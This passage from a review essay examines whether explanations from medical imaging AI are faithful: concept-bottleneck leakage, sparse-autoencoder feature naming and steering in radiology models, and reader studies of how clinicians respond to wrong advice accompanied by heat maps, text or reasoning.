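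Leakage can occur even when the named concepts are irrelevant to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), scores for unrelated concepts still helped to predict the answer, and leakage grew as the number of random concepts increased. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even using only the concepts "3" and "4". For an image of an 8, both scores round to 0, which doesn't show whether the digit is odd or even. The exact scores preserve some of the structure of the image, such as how much the 8 resembles a 3, and f can learn to use that.

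These models are usually called faithful by construction because the answer depends only on the scores. That remains true with leakage, but the names a clinician reads no longer describe everything the scores contain. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaking score can't be read as the probability that the finding is present. Correcting a score also becomes misleading. If a doctor lowers the score of 0.40 to 0, the answer changes to "no", and the doctor will wrongly conclude that a suspected pleural line had mattered. High accuracy on the findings doesn't rule out leakage, since the rounded scores in the example are right on all 100 films.

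The simplest remedy is to round the scores. Independent training should also help, because f learns only from doctors' labels and so cannot learn what a score of 0.40 tends to mean. Both can lower accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete, and some of the joint model's advantage on birds may have come from leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a more flexible option, which is to train each score to keep only the information about its concept. It also warns that concept embeddings, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, tend to leak more. *Promises and Pitfalls* examined three other remedies, including sequential training, and none prevented leakage completely.

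None of these remedies checks the first stage. If g has learned to set "pleural line" to 1 whenever it detects a drain, rounding doesn't help, because the drain determines the rounded score. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict the findings accurately this way if the test films have the same bias. The design guarantees only that f uses the scores, so finding out what g used requires editing the image, as with any other model.

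### Sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck also requires doctors to annotate every finding in the training data. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts inside a model that someone has already trained. The model's internal values are hard to read directly, because a single value often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a vector x of these values as a sum of a few learned features:

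x̂ = b + Σ_i h_i d_i

Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i, and h_i is how strongly it is active. The vector b is a constant. If only features 162 and 311 are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, then x̂ = b + 2d₁₆₂ + 0.5d₃₁₁. In the basic version, the strengths come from

h = ReLU(W(x − b) + a)

where W and a are learned, and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i h_i

The first term makes the sum match the original vector. The second penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Training doesn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so someone has to name the features afterwards.

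### SAE-Rad

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used such features to write radiology reports. Its system, SAE-Rad, starts with Rad-DINO, an existing network that summarises a chest film as 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 49,152 features and uses an average of 13.6 per film.

To name a feature, the team took the ten films that activated it most and gave their reports to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looked for what the reports had in common. In the published example, Claude counted an enlarged heart in seven reports and an abnormal aorta in five, while two reports mentioned neither. Claude named the feature "an enlarged cardiac silhouette (cardiomegaly) in conjunction with thoracic aortic abnormalities". A patient with an enlarged heart and a normal aorta might well activate it, and that patient's report would then include an abnormal aorta because of the feature's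 name.

For a new X-ray, Claude receives the names and strengths of the active features and writes the findings. It can also receive the reason for the X-ray and the patient's earlier reports. Adding this information raised a score for factual agreement with the radiologist's report from 32.7% to 38.5% on 60 X-rays, so some of the correct statements probably came from the added text rather than the image.

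On the full test set, SAE-Rad scored 37.2% on this measure, about the same as the much larger CheXagent (36.9%) and below Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (50.4%). One radiologist reviewed reports on ten films and found clinically significant errors in three of SAE-Rad's sentences and eight of CheXagent's. Abdulaal and colleagues also call SAE-Rad "verifiably faithful" to the image model, but that claim needs different evidence because these results measure only accuracy.

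They tested two features that they selected by hand, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. They raised or lowered a feature, rebuilt the 768 numbers, and used a separate image generator to draw a chest film from them. A pacemaker appeared or disappeared as expected. This is good evidence that the two features carry the information in their names. But the test covers only two of 49,152 features, and the generator isn't part of the reporting system. A reader can trace a sentence in the report to a feature, but the experiment doesn't show what in the film activated that feature, or whether the other features are named correctly.

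### Whether a feature affects the output

To show that a feature matters to a diagnosis or report, researchers have to change it inside the model that produces the output. MedFocus names anatomical regions, but it changes the image rather than features inside the model. The studies below all use open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

The clearest effect on a diagnostic answer comes from a feature with no medical meaning. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 158 cases in which MedGemma-4B changed its yes/no answer about a chest X-ray when the question was reworded. One feature in layer 17 responded to the question's framing. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, and fully reversed the change of answer in 15% of cases. Holding the feature at a fixed value reduced such contradictions by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.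 An explanation that listed only clinical findings would omit this cause.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, measured how individual features affected whole reports. They zeroed about 500 candidate features per layer, one at a time, and used an automatic grader called GREEN to count the errors in reports on 100 films. Then they suppressed the features that seemed to cause errors and doubled those that seemed to prevent them. With RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter radiology model, the GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% on 3,314 test films, but the number of significant errors also rose.

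| Errors in RadVLM's reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| Comparisons with earlier films | 265 | 202 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The score improved because a recovered finding raises GREEN more than a false one lowers it. On a second collection of films, total errors fell by 713. The edits clearly change the model's reports, but whether they improve them depends on the films and on how much a false finding matters.

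The roles assigned to single features are less certain. In layer 16, zeroing a single feature reduced severity errors for 450 of the 500 candidates and increased them for 14. In layer 24, it increased false findings for 494 of the 500. It seems unlikely that so many features have the same specific role. Perhaps almost any disturbance to that layer has this effect, or the unedited reports, which were the comparison for every feature, happened to have an unusual number of such errors. Disturbing the layer in random directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

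In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads instead of features, in models including Hulu-Med and Qwen3-VL-8B. To find the layers involved, they used activation patching. They copied internal values from a run without a misleading sentence into a run with one, and measured how far the answer moved back toward that of the clean run. They then silenced single heads in those layers to find the ones that mattered most. When a misleading sentence came before the question, Hulu-Med-4B followed it 44.6% of the time. Silencing six selected heads reduced this to 14.4%, while silencing six random heads as a control reduced it only to 40.8%.

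Zhu and colleagues say that accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, citing the 0.5% of answers that went from right to wrong. But that figure seems to describe the misleading questions, because subtracting it from the 30.8% that went from wrong to right gives almost exactly the fall from 44.6% to 14.4%. Their better evidence is that they rejected heads whose removal harmed accuracy on ordinary questions. The experiment convincingly identifies part of the mechanism by which misleading text changes an answer, but it doesn't show which medical findings the model used, because the heads don't correspond to named medical concepts.

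### Whether the name is right

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2 and had GPT-4o name the features using text but not the X-rays. They scored each name by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 names (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, about the score expected from guessing.

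A feature's name can predict when the feature is active and still be wrong about what it does. The team tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal values, as the model wrote reports on 7,906 studies. Turning up a feature named for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, changed "No pleural effusion" to "a small left pleural effusion" in one report. It also changed the likely cause of a shadow from infection to partial lung collapse. Another feature was named for doctors telephoning urgent findings to a colleague. The name predicted the feature's activity well (0.86), but turning the feature up hardly ever produced a mention of a telephone call. In one report, it added a pneumothorax and a second effusion.

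Even for the best feature, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the expected way. About 35% of reports didn't change at all. Some of these are not failures, since steering toward an effusion shouldn't change a report that already describes one. The steering was also crude because it was applied with the same strength at every word. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the features may also mix several concepts.

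Naming a feature by its effect on the model's output might work better. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose vision-language model an empty image, increased the activation of one feature in its image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image. Combining this method with the images that most activate the feature produced the best names. For a medical feature, the two methods could also be used to check each other, because a disagreement would reveal a name like the one about telephone calls.

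### Whether the listed features account for the answer

Features can have accurate names and real effects and still leave out what determined the answer. Autoencoder studies usually report how much of the variation in the model's internal values the features reproduce, which is 84.3% for SAE-Rad, but a high percentage does not rule out this omission. Suppose a model's internal vector has two parts, one for the brightness of the film with a variance of 96, and one for the chest drain with a variance of 4. An autoencoder that captures only brightness reproduces 96% of the variation, but its features explain none of a diagnosis that depends on the drain alone. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, similarly found with ordinary images that the features that mattered most for reconstruction were not necessarily useful for prediction.

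A more direct test is to replace the internal values with the autoencoder's version and let the model continue. If the features contain what the model needs, its report should stay the same. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried something close to this when they blended edited reconstructions into the internal values. The results got sharply worse once the reconstruction made up a quarter of the blend, which they attribute to errors in the reconstruction. They avoided the problem by adding only the difference that their edits made:

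x′ = x + α (x̂ after the edit − x̂ before the edit)

Any error common to both reconstructions cancels out. This is a sensible way to steer a model, but whatever the features miss stays in x and still influences the report. The team's claim that a few hundred features can describe a medical model is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

Suppose the active features for the invented pneumothorax film include "pleural line" and "collapsed lung", and both are correctly named and can change the answer. To test whether these two features are enough to produce the answer, a researcher would have to remove everything else from the model's internal values, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and check whether the model still answered "pneumothorax".

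## How explanations affect clinicians when the model is wrong

Even a fully faithful explanation protects patients only if the clinician notices that the model relied on the wrong evidence. If a heat map marks the chest drain, the radiologist still has to realise that the model relied on the drain and discount its answer. To test whether doctors do this, researchers have given them wrong advice along with explanations.

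An explanation can be medically wrong, for example by citing a pleural line that isn't on the X-ray. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, even if everything it says about the patient is true.

### Heat maps from biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large experiment on this in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and participants judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI advice, six came with it, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical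 colleague.

Some of the advice came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). A randomly chosen group of 226 participants also received heat maps. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, from the 73% that clinicians achieved without AI.

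| Source of the advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.2 points more accurate than those who didn't, not much more than the 1.5-point difference with the standard model. If clinicians had taken the odd heat maps as a warning, the maps should have helped far more when the model was biased. Most of the fall in accuracy without heat maps came from lower specificity: clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

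The biased models' heat maps highlighted medically irrelevant features, but they probably reflected fairly faithfully how the models reached their answers. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the team had trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age, and its heat map marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the problem to be obvious and expected participants to notice it. But a bright patch over the collarbones doesn't show that the model is estimating age. Radiologists might have worked this out more often than these participants, who treat patients in hospital wards and took part through a web survey.

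### Text, heat maps and boxes

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 films with AI advice that named one finding. The advice came with no explanation for 20 films, a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, text for 20, and both for 20. The advice was right 70% of the time. One network produced all of it, but the participants thought they were using four different models.

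When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Text was most harmful when they had rated it highly but the advice was wrong. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than if they had received no explanation. A text can presumably get a high rating if it describes a shadow on the lung correctly but attributes it to the wrong disease.

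Medically poor explanations sometimes helped participants notice the model's errors. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a partial lung collapse, and its poorly rated explanations helped participants reject the advice. Text and a heat map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. But across all the films, none of the formats made a significant difference to accuracy.

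Participants liked text explanations best, much as the medical students in the heart-sound study preferred murmur diagrams. Participants judged the model to be 17% less accurate when its advice came with heat maps than when it came with text, although the same network produced the advice in both cases.

Kayser and colleagues varied whether explanations were medically correct, which they note is different from faithfulness. Their network generated its explanations after selecting a finding, and the experiment didn't test whether they described the evidence the network used to select it.

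In another experiment, in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each reviewed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians got local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others got global explanations, which compared the patient's X-ray with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, which was not a significant difference. Physicians accepted advice more readily with local explanations, whether it was right or wrong.

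Every physician in that experiment received some kind of explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed to the errors. It also can't show whether explanations are faithful, because radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical films by hand, and there was no model reasoning to compare them with.

### Radiologists reading GPT-4's reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of written reasoning that current models produce, though it used GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and wrote each diagnosis in their own words.

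One group worked without AI. The others received a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The team kept GPT-4's mistakes in these responses. A range in the table means the rate depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
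|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right advice (%) | 81.2–90.1 | 75.0–87.7 | 90.8–94.0 |
| Followed wrong advice (%) | 25.0–30.6 | 63.3–80.0 | 30.4 |

(For the ranked list, the percentages refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list but not with the short answer, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the short answer as with the reasoning. These rates are imprecise because the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases.

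The reasoning group's advantage over the short-answer group seems to have come mostly from correct advice. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists in the reasoning group were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format that makes radiologists agree with it more often can raise their accuracy even if they never evaluate the reasoning.

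To try to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice, the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Clinicians' accuracy was 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The team notes that this analysis leaves out cases where the AI's support made a larger difference. In a regression on all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, the reasoning still had an advantage. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether reading the reasoning helps beyond the benefit of getting a better answer.

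Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of the explanations and recorded whether they were correct, but didn't test their faithfulness. In the example they print, GPT-4 diagnoses an eye cancer that has spread. Every finding about the patient in its reasoning, including the mass behind the eye and the masses in the liver, appears in the written description, so the diagnosis may have come entirely from the text. A radiologist who confirmed the findings on the scans would not discover this.

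### Favourable ratings and faster reports

Reader studies of newer vision-language models have relied more on radiologists' opinions. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared showing radiologists only a list of predicted abnormalities with showing them the model's full reasoning. When they had the reasoning, radiologists were much more likely to agree that the AI had improved their decision. But they also received a draft report with it, which may account for some of the difference.

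In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists averaged 26.25 minutes per case without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. They could copy and edit the model's report, so much of the saving may have come from typing less. Some could also have come from checking less, which would be a problem whenever the model was wrong. The paper calls its findings preliminary perceptions and says accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

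In both surveys, radiologists judged whether the AI had avoided biasing them towards incorrect conclusions. This is hard for them to judge, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer usually doesn't know it's wrong. Like other expert ratings, their answers mainly measure plausibility.

### Checking a finding against the film

An explanation can help a clinician catch a mistake even if it is unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a patient's lung has fully re-expanded but the chest drain is still in place. A model answers "pneumothorax" because it detects the drain, but its explanation cites a pleural line at the left apex. A radiologist who looks there will find no line and can reject the answer.

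Checking the explanation against the film works less well when the model misses a pneumothorax in an untreated patient. The model might write that both lungs are fully expanded. To check that, the radiologist has to inspect the edges of both lungs, which is most of the work of reading the film for a pneumothorax. The check also doesn't reveal the model's reliance on the chest drain when the pleural line it cites is really there.

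To check a cited finding, the clinician also has to look at the film. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured this with 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, with AI advice that was wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there.

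When the advice was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the advice and the film 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the film for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3), but the share of their time spent on it hardly changed.

Participants rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time with the card and 51.2% without it. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference, about nine decisions out of 168, as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card, participants accepted more than 40% of the wrong advice. The researchers had specified the advice in advance, so the experiment couldn't test whether an explanation was faithful to a model.

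Explanations that expose errors may not be the ones that doctors trust most. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about several ways of explaining an AI system's assessment of how far a cancer had spread. One format let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but it explained little about how the system had chosen the stage. Radiologists most trusted a format that resembled clinical reasoning. They found another format abstract and hard to interpret, but when that format revealed errors in the overall decision, their confidence in the system fell.

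### Varying faithfulness itself

None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same answer. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer, although it concerns insulin doses, not images. Its system recommended a dose and listed how much each of the patient's features contributed to it. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features and showed doctors the list without telling them it had been altered.

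A shuffled list no longer reflects how the model reached its answer. Experts also checked that the altered lists didn't match any plausible clinical situation, so the lists were medically wrong too, and a doctor could reject them from medical knowledge alone. An explanation that makes medical sense but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer is a harder problem.

To test the effect of faithfulness alone, researchers could give two groups of radiologists different explanations of the same wrong answer, both true of the film. For the patient whose lung has re-expanded, one explanation would cite the drain, which determined the answer. The other would cite air under the skin, which is also visible and often accompanies a pneumothorax, but edits to the film had shown that it did not affect the answer. The researchers would then compare how often each group accepted the diagnosis. Jabbour's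 participants seldom acted on heat maps that marked irrelevant areas, so a third group should also be told outright that the model would have answered "no" without the drain.
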